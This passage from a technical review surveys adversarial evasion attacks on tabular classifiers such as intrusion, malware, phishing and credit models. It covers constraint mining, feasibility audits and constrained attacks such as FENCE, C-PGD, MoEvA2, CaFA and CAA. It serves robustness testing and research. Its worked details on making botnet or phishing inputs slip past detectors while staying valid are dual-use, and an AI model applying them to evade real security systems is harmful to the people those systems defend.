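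The random values also make the test easier. A student's new age could be anything above 35, and a set of rules that catches a 70-year-old student may miss a 36-year-old one. Attacks usually try to keep their changes small, so they may evade the rules more often than these random violations do.

No golden constraints existed for the phishing data, so Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote five. Several are close to logical necessities. For example, a web address can't contain more digits than characters, and the shares of two kinds of link on a page can't add up to more than 100%. When they later tried to build real phishing pages from attacked vectors, they found that the mined constraints included simple rules like the one about digits but lacked the subtler relations between shares of links. This fits the form of the mined constraints, which can compare two records but can't add two features.

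For a new dataset, it is therefore best to take golden constraints from the feature code or file format where possible, and to report soundness separately for each. An average of 75% across four rules could mean that the set catches three-quarters of the violations of each rule, or all the violations of three rules and none of the fourth.

### Rules from language models

A mining algorithm uses only the values in a dataset, so it can't infer from the column name "subtotal" that the column probably holds a price times a quantity. Language models can use column names and descriptions, and several recent systems have them propose rules that a program then checks against the data. In *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), the language model gets only the description of the dataset and its columns. The system then tests each proposed rule on the training data and discards or revises the unreliable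 ones.

In *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026) give a language model summary statistics and 100 sample records from a table. The model generates candidate rules in executable form: equations, linear inequalities and restrictions on which categories can occur together. A program tests each rule on the full table and keeps those violated by at most 0.5% of the records they apply to. If a rule fails, the model receives up to 20 of the violating records and can revise the rule up to three times.

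They tested the rules on hidden records, half of them valid and half violations. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the language model, rules from a single prompt without any checking caught 44% of the violations of the category rules, and rules from the full procedure caught 97%. For inequalities the figure rose from 68% to 83%, and for equations from 95% to 100%. The counterexamples were important to this improvement. On a dataset about news articles, the procedure found about 46 valid rules on average with them and 19 without.

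The biggest advantage over CaFA's denial constraints is that rules written as code can express equations, such as those that multiply a price by a quantity. But the datasets came with detailed descriptions of every column, which many real tables lack. They are also public, so the language models may have seen material about them in training. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that passing the check shows only that a rule fits the data. A plausible but false rule will pass if the table contains too few exceptions.

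Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2025), in *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking*, reverse the order. Their system, NetNomos, first mines rules from network data, and a language model then removes those that make no sense. This filtering addresses the main difficulty with mining in a rich rule language, which is that thousands of rules may fit the data by coincidence. Sheatsley and colleagues had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Some of their mined clauses matched rules that experts already knew, such as that a connection the target refuses carries no data. Others described how one type of attack in the dataset spread its failed connections across machines, which is a habit of those attackers and could change.

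NetNomos can express more kinds of rules than the older methods. Within 24 hours it learned nearly all the known rules on four network datasets, missing two on one dataset and six on another. A miner of denial constraints found fewer because its language could not express some of the rules. When a language model filtered the rules, at least 98.1% of those it kept were meaningful, but it discarded more than 23.9% of the meaningful ones. A constraint set filtered this way would therefore rarely reject valid traffic because of a meaningless rule. Hè and colleagues made the meaningless rules for this test by swapping the conclusions of true "if … then" rules and keeping the results that still fitted the data. Rules that hold only by coincidence in real traffic may be harder to spot.

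Mined rules also need updating, and Zhou and colleagues warn that without updates a database may flag valid new records as errors. If a genuine new record breaks a clause from Valiant's algorithm, the algorithm can delete the clause. EviDC instead adds a condition to a denial constraint so that the new pair of records no longer violates it. It stops comparing a new record with an old one once the pair can no longer break any existing constraint, and it doesn't have to mine the whole table again. Neither kind of update establishes whether the new record is genuine, so somebody has to check that before the rules change.

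### When a record is only unusual

Many attacks on tabular models have no explicit rules for how features relate to each other. In their 2025 review of 53 studies, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 14 relied on handwritten rules and five extracted rules automatically. Thirteen studies, some of which also used explicit rules, tried to preserve the relations implicitly. Most of these used generative models, which learn to produce new records that resemble the training data.

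The simplest substitute for a rule is a correlation, which measures how closely two features rise and fall together. In the loan data, larger loans tend to have higher instalments. The example loan of 10,000 has an instalment of 332.14 over 36 months, but the instalment would be 222.44 over 60 months. If an attack lowers the 36-month instalment to 300, the new value lies between these two valid ones, and a check based only on how instalments vary with loan amounts would not flag it. The same check might flag a genuine loan with a very high interest rate because its instalment is far above the usual value for a loan of its size.

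Correlations are more useful where few exact rules are known, as with program files. Bostani, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Constraints in Feature Space*, learned which features of Android apps depend on each other, and report that these dependencies help distinguish realisable from unrealisable attacks on a malware detector. The dependencies are imperfect evidence, though, and don't prove that no app could have a given combination of features.

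A trained encoder, a neural network that turns a record into a shorter list of numbers, can learn more complicated patterns. By training on genuine records, it learns which values tend to occur together. Ben-Tov and colleagues list one attack that uses such a model in place of explicit rules. However, an encoder doesn't show why a record is invalid. It can at most measure how well the record fits the usual patterns, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. A cut-off strict enough to reject records with small contradictions also rejects rare but valid ones.

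Generative models have the same weakness, which can be measured with the rules from Zhao and colleagues. They trained four generative models on each of seven real tables and checked the new records against the rules mined from the real ones. On average, the best model broke a category rule in 3.1% of its records and the worst in 36.4%. But in the five tables with equations, between 98% and 100% of the generated records broke at least one equation. These errors were too large to be due to rounding, since the best models averaged 0.45 on a measure of how closely the generated values followed the equations, where 1 is perfect.

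An attack that relies on a generative model to keep its feature vectors realistic can still produce impossible ones. If the feature code calculates a total from other columns, writing that equation down as a constraint is safer than relying on the model to learn it. The model can then be used only for relations that nobody can state.

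## Counting how many adversarial examples are infeasible

An attack's success rate normally ignores whether the adversarial examples follow the rules for valid inputs. In their review of attacks on tabular models, Dyrmishi and colleagues give the standard formula as the number of adversarial examples that the model misclassifies divided by the number that the attack generated. A misclassified traffic record with half a protocol therefore counts as much as one that an attacker could send. With a tested set of rules, one can check the attack's output and find what share of the successful examples are infeasible.

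### From raw output to three figures

The audit starts with the test on clean records described earlier. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, checked eight equations that follow from how the program CICFlowMeter computes traffic features, such as "bytes per second = total bytes ÷ duration". Every clean test record satisfied all eight. The test can also catch a misapplied filter. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, print a filter that keeps a record only if the protocol is TCP and the service and connection flag are ones that TCP allows. They label it as the TCP case, and presumably treat other protocols separately. Used alone, this filter would reject every genuine UDP record, which a run on clean data would reveal immediately.

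The audit should attack only records that the model classifies correctly, since otherwise it counts errors the model was already making as successes of the attack. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) select records this way in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*. As a control, they also change each feature by a random amount within the same limit as the attack, and subtract the share of records on which this noise alone changes the model's answer.

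After the attack, the auditor has to undo any scaling, because the rules apply to the original units. Suppose the traffic detector divides each feature by its largest value in the training data: 100 connections, an average of 1,000 bytes and a total of 50,000 bytes. The genuine record (10, 500, 5,000) becomes (0.1, 0.5, 0.1). The total is no longer the product of the other two numbers, so a check on the scaled record would reject it. Undoing the scaling also shows how large the changes are. Zaro's attacks worked on standardised logarithms of the features, where a limit of ε = 0.2 looks small but lets a typical feature almost double in the original units.

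Undoing the scaling often leaves small arithmetic errors, such as 9.9999998 connections, so counts and category columns need rounding and equations need a small tolerance. The rounding method can change the result. Grini and colleagues describe rounding binary features to the nearest whole number, but their printed algorithm "casts" them to integers, which in Python usually turns 0.9 into 0. If an attack had lowered a record's TCP column to 0.9, casting would leave the record without a protocol, while rounding would leave it valid. Either method produces a new vector, which the model has to classify again. Otherwise the audit may count a vector as a success even though the model now classifies it correctly.

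It is best to record the failures of each rule separately. If nearly all the infeasible vectors break only the equation for total bytes, recomputing one column would repair them. If they change features that the attacker can't control, the attack needs a different search. A rule that accounts for most of the failures is also worth checking in case it is wrong.

The audit then reports three shares of the same attacked records: those the model misclassifies, those that satisfy every rule, and those that meet both conditions. The third is the *feasible success rate*, and it can't be calculated from the other two. When Simonetto and colleagues ran an older attack on their random forest for botnet traffic, 79% of the results satisfied the constraints and the model misclassified 13%. If these two properties were unrelated, about 10% would have had both, but none did. On web addresses, the same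 attack produced similar separate shares, 84% and 11%, but 8.5% of the results had both properties.

The same vector must also have both properties. Some attacks produce many candidates for each record, and one may satisfy the rules while another fools the model. This is how the search by Simonetto and colleagues could score 100% on each property separately for program files but only 39% on both together.

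### An invented audit

Suppose an auditor attacks 1,000 malicious traffic records that a detector catches. The detector misclassifies 900 of the 1,000 resulting vectors. Of the 1,000, 150 satisfy every rule, and the detector misclassifies 120 of those. The usual success rate is 90% and the feasible success rate is 12%.

Even the 120 may include vectors that no attacker could produce. The auditor therefore draws 20 of them at random and asks an engineer to generate real traffic for each. Choosing the 20 that look easiest would make the attack seem more dangerous than it is. An attempt succeeds if the traffic does what the attacker wants and the detector still misses it after the system's own code extracts its features.

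The last condition is there because rebuilt traffic may not have exactly the intended features. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports an example with PANDA, an attack that alters the time gaps between packets. PANDA's changes became less effective when the researchers saved the traffic to a packet-capture file and read it back in.

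The engineer succeeds with 11 of the 20, or 55%. Applied to all 120 vectors, this gives an estimate of 66 realisable successes, or 6.6% of the attacked records. The uncertainty is large with so small a sample. One standard way to calculate it is the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where p̂ is the observed share, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for a 95% range. With p̂ = 0.55 and n = 20, the range is 34% to 74%, or roughly 41 to 89 of the 120 vectors. If the engineer had tried 60 vectors and succeeded with 33, the estimate would still be 66, but the range would narrow to about 51 to 80.

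This range accounts only for sampling error. The engineer may have failed with some of the nine others for lack of time or skill, in which case the true number of realisable vectors is higher. The estimate also assumes that none of the 780 misclassified vectors that broke a rule is realisable, which holds only if every rule is correct.

To test that assumption, the engineer can also try a random 20 of the 780. A single success would mean that a rule is false or the checker has a bug. Twenty failures would be weaker evidence, because even if 14% of the 780 were realisable, a sample of 20 would miss them all about one time in 20. That 14% would be about 109 vectors, more than the 66 in the original estimate.

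Rebuilding is sometimes impossible because, as Sheatsley and colleagues point out, intrusion datasets do not always include the packet captures behind the features. They instead required each feature of an attacked record to stay within the range observed for its original class. For example, a record of a flooding attack had to keep a packet rate seen in other flooding attacks. This rules out some useless vectors, but because it checks each feature separately, it can miss combinations of individually normal values that would not work as an attack.

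An audit that doesn't rebuild any inputs can report feasible vectors but not realisable ones. Nassiri and colleagues call their result "model-space vulnerability" because their attack could change every feature and followed no rules about how features relate. They do not present it as evidence that every altered record could be real traffic.

### Published rates

Sheatsley and colleagues checked PGD's adversarial examples against the rules they had mined with Valiant's algorithm. They attacked models trained on network traffic and phishing pages, and each step could move a continuous feature by 1% of its range. After more than ten steps, at least 60% of the examples on each dataset broke a rule, and the highest rate was the 82% mentioned earlier.

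False rules may account for some of these violations. At most 1.7% of clean records failed in the earlier test, but false rules could reject a larger share of attacked records, because attacks push records towards unusual combinations that the training data may have lacked. The count could also miss infeasible examples, because these rules were learned with k = 1, and such rules accept many impossible vectors.

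Grini and colleagues got a similar maximum, 80.3%, on the same network dataset, using rules about which services and flags each protocol allows. They ran seven standard attacks on a neural network, altering only malicious records. They then tested whether the examples also fooled other models, before and after filtering out the invalid ones, and measured the damage as a percentage called severity. C&W is an attack that looks for the smallest change that works, and JSMA changes only a few features. Some of the results are below.

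| Model tested | Attack | Severity before filtering | Severity after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | PGD | 54.4 | 0.2 |
| Random forest | PGD | 48.0 | 4.3 |
| Random forest | C&W | 39.2 | 31.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | JSMA | 35.4 | 44.1 |

For most attacks, filtering reduced the severity by between 52% and almost 100%. The increase in the last row is odd, because deleting records can't raise the severity if it is the share of all attacked records that fool the model. It could rise if Grini and colleagues divided by the number of surviving examples, or if the filter's rounding changed some vectors enough to fool the model. The paper doesn't define severity, so a reader can't tell which happened. Dividing by the original number of attacked records throughout, as in the invented audit, prevents deletions from raising the severity.

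Zaro's attacks already followed some simple rules. They changed only 42 of the 82 features, kept values within the training range, rounded whole numbers, and put each minimum, mean and maximum in the right order. Even so, averaged over the eight equations, between 74% and 93% of the altered records broke an equation. The rate was at least 74% even at the smallest limit, ε = 0.05. This is expected because changing one feature in an exact equation independently of the others breaks it, however small the change. A high rate therefore doesn't mean that the records are far from valid ones.

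Silva and colleagues found much larger errors when they attacked 1,000 records of network traffic with just four features, two of them categorical. One of the categorical features, the connection state, had a separate column for each possible state. HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, put values as high as 247,739 into columns that should contain only 0 or 1. Valid records would have had one active state each, or 1,000 in total, but the altered records had more than 8,000.

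This attack changed the model's answer for 81.8% of the records. The tool built by Silva and colleagues then gives each success less weight the farther it is from the original record. The typical distance was 147, against a limit of about 4, so each success received a weight of roughly 0.0014, which reduces 81.8% to 0.12%. The formula never reduces a weight to zero, so even an attack that produced only impossible records would score above zero. Readers could easily mistake the 0.12% for the share of records with feasible successes. Reporting the three figures separately would be clearer.

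These rates are not comparable because each depends on which rules the researchers checked, how they rounded and how far they let the attack run.

### Three layers of validity

All these percentages come from rules or distances, and none involved rebuilding real traffic. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three properties that an audit could test.

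A vector is *rule-valid* if it satisfies every declared rule, which is what "feasible" means here. It is *support-consistent* if it is similar enough to observed data, which requires a reference sample, a score for how well a vector fits that sample (perhaps only among records with the same protocol) and a minimum score. It is *reconstructable* if some valid raw event, such as a packet trace that a parser accepts, produces the vector after feature extraction and preprocessing. The set of reconstructable vectors is the image φ(Z) from the first section, with preprocessing included.

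A vector can have one of these properties without the others. If the score measures distance to the nearest real record, (10, 500, 4,990) may pass because it is close to (10, 500, 5,000), even though it breaks the equation for total bytes. A newly released program may send traffic unlike anything in the sample, and the resulting vector is reconstructable but not support-consistent. Reconstructability is also a weaker requirement than realisability, because the event need not be useful to the attacker.

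El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested only the first property. They attacked a neural network, then repaired the vectors that broke the encoded rules. At ε = 0.1, repair reduced PGD's success rate from 74.6% to 58.8%. The vectors that still succeeded obey the rules, but the experiments did not establish whether they resemble observed traffic or whether any packets could produce them.

Many studies of tabular attacks don't fully cover even the first layer. Dyrmishi and colleagues counted how many of the 53 studies in their review considered each kind of constraint:

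| What the study considered | Studies out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Structure, such as types, ranges and valid categories | 38 |
| Mutability | 33 |
| Relations between features | 28 |
| All three | 13 |

Only 11 studies considered whether an altered record would look plausible to an expert, and six considered whether it kept its true class, for example whether altered malware was still malicious. A study counts as having considered a criterion if it built that criterion into the attack or the evaluation, so even the 13 studies in the last row may not have measured how many of their examples were infeasible. Outsiders would often struggle to measure this themselves, because only 21 of the 61 attacks in the review have public code.

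### Why a high infeasible rate does not make a model robust

In the invented audit, 780 of the 900 misclassified vectors broke a rule. But that count, like PGD's failure against the credit and botnet models, doesn't show how the detector would fare against an attack that looks for feasible vectors. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on financial models, warns that few feasible successes after filtering may mean only that the attack was inefficient at finding them.

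The infeasible rate can vary widely between attacks on the same model. Sheatsley and colleagues found that nearly 60% of PGD examples broke a rule at ten steps. They also designed an attack that changes only the most influential feature at each step. With the same models and rules, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule. PGD usually changes many features at once, which gives it more chances to break one.

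To test whether breaking the equations had helped the attack, Zaro ran it again and recomputed the derived features after every step. With the largest changes allowed, one neural network detected 18.7% of the attacked records before this repair and 20.7% after it. Detection by another fell from 66.7% to 65.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Most records from the original attack were infeasible, but an attack that obeyed the equations did about as well.

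Grini and colleagues found that four attacks produced no valid examples against a convolutional neural network, and they suggest that more complex models may be more robust. However, none of the attacks searched for valid examples, so they may have moved records further from valid traffic on this network than on a simpler model.

The way a study counts infeasible examples can also make a model look stronger. Sheatsley and colleagues tried to repair PGD's invalid examples, and counted any that still broke a rule as correctly classified. This is reasonable if the deployed system has a check that rejects such inputs. But on the phishing data the repair failed for about 40% of the examples, so failed repairs may account for some of the 34% of accuracy they report regaining. An attacker with a better repair method could turn more of those examples into valid inputs.

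Silva and colleagues used a tool that rates robustness from 0 to 100. Under the original image-style attacks, their model scored 83 on average and 73 in the worst case, because the tool discounted nearly all the successful adversarial examples. Under attacks that respected the category rules, the same model scored 65 on average and 13 in the worst case. They warn that a user who relied on the first test could wrongly judge the model robust.

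Evidence of robustness has to come from a search that would have found a misclassified vector if one existed. For a random forest, Zaro used a solver that can prove no such vector exists within the attack's limits. At ε = 0.2, the solver proved this for at least 99.8% of the sampled attack records. The search allowed vectors that break the eight equations as well as those that satisfy them, so the proof covers both.

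## Searching for attacks that obey the rules

Repairing a standard attack's output to make it feasible can undo the attack. Chernikova and Oprea tested this on a neural network that labels internet domains malicious or benign. Without repair, the C&W attack fooled the network on 98% of the malicious domains, but its vectors broke equations such as "average connections = total connections ÷ number of machines". After the researchers recomputed the dependent features, only two of 412 domains still passed as benign. Their own attack, FENCE, keeps the features consistent at every step and succeeded on 98.3% of the same domains within the same distance.

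A tester who had tried only the repaired attack would have judged this network almost immune. One likely reason for the collapse is that C&W changes each record as little as possible, which leaves the vector only just misclassified, so even a small correction can change the classification back. Late repair can be less destructive, as in the test by El-Mahmoud and colleagues, where PGD kept most of its success rate. But a tester can't tell in advance how much a repair will weaken an attack, and so has to look for misclassified vectors among the feasible ones from the start.

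### Penalties in the loss

C-PGD, from Simonetto and colleagues, builds the rules into what PGD maximises. It looks for a change δ that makes the loss large while keeping the penalties for broken rules small:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}\; \Big[\, l(h(x+\delta),\,y) \;-\; \sum_{\omega\in\Omega}\text{penalty}(x+\delta,\,\omega) \Big]$$

Here h is the model's score, y the correct label and ε the distance limit. Suppose the attack has lowered the total in the traffic record (10, 500, 5,000) to 4,900. The penalty for the equation "total = connections × average" is now 100. Its gradient pushes the total back up and pushes the number of connections and the average down. An average of 490 would satisfy the equation, so the penalty can turn a change in one feature into a consistent change in two.

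But satisfying an equation exactly is difficult. If each step changes the average by 20 bytes, the attack moves it from 500 to 480, the product becomes 4,800, and the penalty is 100 again. The loss and the penalty can also pull a feature in opposite directions, and adding rules creates more of these conflicts. On the botnet data, which has 360 relations between features, C-PGD found no successful attacks that satisfied them all. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to penalty gradients that differ from or oppose each other.

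C-PGD also leaves some penalties out of the gradient because they aren't convex, which roughly means they don't have a single valley. The rule that a loan runs for 36 or 60 months is an example, since its penalty is zero at two separate points. A repair function enforces these rules after each step.

### Recomputing the loan

The attack in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, by Simonetto and colleagues, has a repair step that recomputes derived features, such as the instalment in the loan data. If the attack lowers only the instalment of the example loan, from 332.14 to 300, the repair step restores it to 332.14.

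To keep the 300 at the same rate and term, the attack has to lower the loan amount from 10,000 to the value that the loan equation gives for L:

$$L = I\,\frac{(1+R)^T-1}{R(1+R)^T} = 300 \times \frac{1.01^{36}-1}{0.01\times 1.01^{36}} \approx 9{,}032$$

The instalment and the loan amount now both fall, and their effects on the predicted risk of default may partly cancel. Suppose that near this loan the predicted risk rises by 0.4 percentage points per extra dollar of instalment and falls by 0.01 points per extra dollar borrowed. Lowering the instalment alone by $32.14 would cut the risk by 12.9 points. Borrowing $968 less adds 9.7 points, so the consistent change cuts the risk by only 3.2 points.

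In this example, PGD would move the loan amount the wrong way. It considers each feature separately, so it would raise the loan, because a larger loan lowers the risk when the instalment stays the same. But borrowing 500 more adds 16.61 to the instalment, and once the instalment is recomputed, the risk is 1.6 points higher than before. The attack can avoid this mistake by including the loan's effect on the instalment in the gradient. Each extra dollar borrowed adds 0.0332 dollars to the instalment, so its full effect on the risk is −0.01 + 0.0332 × 0.4, or about +0.003 points. Because this is positive, the attack lowers the loan. The repair step in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* runs after the gradient step and doesn't feed back into it, so that attack can still make this mistake.

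### Moving related features together

FENCE never leaves the feasible region. The user groups features that have to change together into families and picks a representative for each. At every step, the attack finds the modifiable feature with the largest gradient. If that feature belongs to a family, the attack changes the family's representative and recomputes the other members. If the new vector is too far from the original, the attack halves the change until the vector is within the limit. If the feature has no family, the attack changes only that feature.

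In the botnet data, each family holds the features for one network port, and its representative feature is the number of packets sent. The attack adds connections on that port, sets the bytes and duration within the ranges that the number of packets allows, and then updates the totals, minimums and maximums. Chernikova and Oprea report a success rate of 99% at a Euclidean distance of 16. One successful vector needed just 12 extra connections on port 443. The attack only adds traffic, so the botnet's existing connections don't change.

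The researchers also tried choosing at random which features to change. On the domain data, this still worked for 91.7% of the domains, so the attack succeeded mostly because it kept the features consistent. Choosing the size of the changes at random as well reduced success to 57%. On the botnet data, both random versions did poorly, and the attack needed the gradient.

Somebody has to define the families and write the update code by hand for each new system, and a rule that links several families, such as a total across ports, needs its own code. The output also depends on which features are listed as mutable. One feasible vector raised the age of a domain's registration from 349 to 3,616, but an attacker can only get an older domain by waiting or buying one.

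### Handing the vector to a solver

Simonetto and colleagues gave PGD's output to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, and used it to search for a nearby vector that obeyed the rules. On the botnet data, the solver found one every time, but none of them fooled the model. On the credit data, it found one within the distance limit for only 2.4% of the requests, and none of those fooled the model either.

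The traffic record (10, 500, 3,000) shows how this can happen. Dividing the three features by 100, 1,000 and 50,000, as in the audit example, makes distances comparable. The nearest consistent record with a whole number of connections is then (8, 497, 3,976). The solver has undone about half of the attack's change to the total, so a detector that switched to "benign" only at 3,000 bytes will flag the record again. The record (10, 300, 3,000) is also consistent and keeps the low total, but the solver doesn't choose it because it is farther away and the solver doesn't take the detector into account.

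Sheatsley and colleagues try to preserve the misclassification by letting the solver change only a few features. They count how many mined clauses each feature's current value satisfies, free the 20% of features with the lowest counts, and fix the rest. Their solver then tries values for the free features and backtracks whenever a clause fails. When the data has only 10 or 11 features, the solver can change just two, which is often too few to repair a PGD example. But it can repair nearly all the examples from their own attack, which changes one feature per step.

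They had first tried enforcing the rules at every step, and found that the valid region around some inputs was split into small, disconnected parts. A simple example is a rule that two binary features must be equal. An attack that changes one feature at a time can only get from (0, 0) to (1, 1) through (0, 1) or (1, 0), and the rule forbids both. An attack can still reach (1, 1) by breaking the rule temporarily, or by changing both features at once, as FENCE does.

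CaFA refines the attack more before calling the solver. Its version of PGD moves each feature in proportion to that feature's range, rounds integer features to whole numbers at every step, and changes categorical features only by switching from one category to another. CaFA then reruns the attack several times, each time freezing the feature that contributes least. The solver fixes any remaining rule violations, letting as few features change as possible, up to half of them.

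On the phishing data, Ben-Tov and colleagues found that running the solver under their mined denial constraints lowered the share of vectors that fooled the model from 94% to 63.5%, but raised the share that both fooled it and satisfied the constraints from 47% to 58.5%. By that second measure, MoEvA2 reached 43.5% and C-PGD 3.4% in the same test. However, CaFA needs gradients, so it can't attack a random forest directly.

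### Evolutionary search

MoEvA2, the second attack from Simonetto and colleagues, needs only the model's output score. It starts with many copies of the original record, which already satisfies the rules. In each generation it combines pairs of records, taking some features from each, and then alters mutable features at random. It rates every record by the model's score for the malicious class, the distance from the original, and the sum of the penalties. It gives priority to records that no other record beats on all three, and among the rest it gives priority to variety.

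Because the attack keeps many candidates, it can hold on to a record that fools the model but breaks a rule, and later combine it with one that obeys the rule. The results that the researchers published in 2022 show how much this helped against neural networks (all figures are percentages of the attacked records):

| Data | Attack | Satisfies the rules | Misclassified | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
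| Credit | PGD | 0 | 22.2 | 0 |
| Credit | PGD, then solver | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit | C-PGD | 61.7 | 22.0 | 9.85 |
| Credit | MoEvA2 | 100 | 99.9 | 97.48 |
| Botnet | PGD | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Botnet | PGD, then solver | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Botnet | C-PGD | 0 | 17.6 | 0 |
| Botnet | MoEvA2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the credit data, MoEvA2, which obeyed the rules, fooled the network more than four times as often as PGD, which ignored them. PGD could also have chosen any vector that MoEvA2 found, so its 22% success rate reflected its weakness on this kind of data. An unconstrained attack's success rate is therefore not an upper limit on what a constrained attack might achieve.

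The search can also discard a record that fools the model and satisfies every rule, in favor of records that are closer to the original or have a better score. On one credit model, running the search for 1,000 generations instead of 100 made it slightly less successful. When Simonetto and colleagues made the population ten times larger, success rose steadily with the number of generations, but the search took 3.4 times as much computing time. Saving every valid, successful record as soon as it appears would also prevent the loss.

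### Combining gradients and search

MoEvA2 is slow, so in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* Simonetto and colleagues re-examined why C-PGD did so badly. Their improved version, CAPGD, starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. It carries part of each move into the next, repairs any broken equations after every step, and runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby. Across four datasets and five neural networks, it succeeded on all 132 records where C-PGD had succeeded and on 6,597 others. The repair mattered only on the credit data, where it cut the accuracy under attack of a network called TabNet to 6.3%, compared with 30.4% without the repair.

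The combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and then MoEvA2 on the records where CAPGD failed. The table gives *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. An infeasible vector counts as correctly classified.

| Data | Network | No attack | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Credit | VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
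| Credit | STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Botnet | TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Botnet | VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Botnet | STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

CAA took 10 seconds against RLN on the credit data, while MoEvA2 alone took 50. CAPGD never succeeded against any network on the botnet data, so running it first only added time.

To find out what blocked CAPGD on the botnet data, the researchers split the rules into groups. One equation, which sets two sums of packet counts equal and involves 90 features, was enough to stop CAPGD against all five networks. With only that equation enforced, CAA still cut VIME's accuracy to 2.8%. The repair step, as the paper describes it, handles only equations with a single feature on the left, so it would skip this one. Rewriting the equation to isolate one mutable feature might be worth trying before concluding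 that gradients are useless on such data.

### Do the rules protect a model?

Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that domain constraints make models more robust. When they forced PGD's phishing examples to obey the mined rules, the model regained up to 34 percentage points of accuracy. Ben-Tov and colleagues put the best feasible success rate from that work at 60%. Using CaFA, they reached 87.6% on the same phishing data, with rules mined by the same algorithm. They argue that the rules hinder attacks much less than the earlier study suggested.

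Their own runs support this, because the model and the rules stayed the same while the attack improved. Their reimplementation of the earlier PGD attack had a feasible success rate of 32.4%, and tuning PGD better raised it to 67.1%. CaFA's version of PGD reached 82.5%, and changing fewer features brought it to 87.6%. Most of the apparent protection in the weakest run was due to the weakness of the attack. The 34 points have a similar problem, since Sheatsley and colleagues counted every failed repair as a correct classification.

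But the 87.6% depends on rules that let a great deal through. On the bank data, rules of this type caught only 7.9% of deliberate violations. Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran CaFA under their denial constraints, which caught 75%, and its feasible success rate fell on all three datasets:

| Data | Rules from Valiant's algorithm | Denial constraints | Genuine records that satisfy the denial constraints |
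|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 87.6% | 58.5% | 95.4% |
| Bank | 87.8% | 27.3% | 88.3% |
| Income | 83.2% | 32.4% | 84.7% |

Better rules reduced the attack's success rate by about 60 points on the bank data. This drop may overstate the protection, because some of the denial constraints are false and may have rejected vectors that a real client could produce. The solver also failed to satisfy all the rules for about a third of the bank records, and a better search might have succeeded on some of them. The drop may also understate the protection, because the constraints miss a quarter of the deliberate violations, so some of the remaining 27.3% may be vectors that no real client could produce.

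Both groups are partly right. True rules can only take options away from an attacker, but how many useful options are left depends heavily on the model. Under the same hand-written rules for the botnet data, CAA reduced TabNet's accuracy to zero and had no effect on STG. A defender who knows only that the domain has 360 constraints can't tell which case applies.

### Newer models and benchmarks

Since 2025, researchers have tested these attacks on tabular foundation models. These models are pretrained on huge numbers of synthetic tables. The user gives them some labelled rows along with the new ones, and they make predictions without further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tested two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with CAA. Their robust accuracy on the credit data was 8.5% and 10.2% respectively, against 52.6% for STG. Two other conventional networks, RLN and TabNet,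 did even worse, falling to almost zero under CAA in the 2024 tests.

These foundation models may also help attackers. An attacker without access to the target can train a stand-in, find vectors that fool it, and submit them to the real system. A foundation model is a convenient stand-in because it needs little data. In the paper's experiments, vectors made to fool one also fooled random forests and XGBoost.

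The tests use TabularBench's datasets on credit, web addresses and intensive-care patients. They omit its botnet dataset, on which gradient attacks have the most trouble, because it has 756 features and the foundation models accept at most 500. The researchers also left out CaFA because its rule miner can't process the number of constraints in these datasets. The published scores therefore depend mainly on CAA, and a different attack might lower them.

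NetDiffuser (2026) makes adversarial network traffic records with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data. Such a model can change many features together without anyone listing the families. But generative models often break equations, as they did in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, so generated traffic needs the same checks as any other attack's output. One way to add them is to recompute the derived features after every step, as Zaro does.

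### What a failed search proves

If a constrained search finds nothing, the tester has learned that this attack, with this budget, distance limit and set of rules, found no feasible success. This can be very weak evidence. Simonetto and colleagues varied the number of search iterations in CAA on the botnet data:

| Network | 100 iterations | 200 iterations | 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.0% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
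| VIME | 40.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

After 100 iterations, RLN looked about as robust as STG, but an attack with ten times that budget broke it completely. A tester should therefore keep raising the budget until accuracy stops changing, and report the accuracy at each budget. Even a plateau doesn't prove robustness, since RLN's accuracy fell only from 95.8% to 94.0% between 50 and 100 iterations.

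Relaxing the rules can help explain why an attack fails. When the researchers kept only the 34 limits on bytes per packet and dropped the other relations between features, CAPGD cut VIME's accuracy from 95.1% to zero, so the other rules had been blocking the search. STG stayed at 95.3% under every subset of the rules they tried, and also when they raised the distance limit from 0.5 to 5. The difficulty of satisfying the relations therefore probably wasn't what stopped the attack on STG. The network might rely on features that the attacker can't change, which would be a real obstacle. Or its scores might give the search too little guidance, which a different attack could get around.

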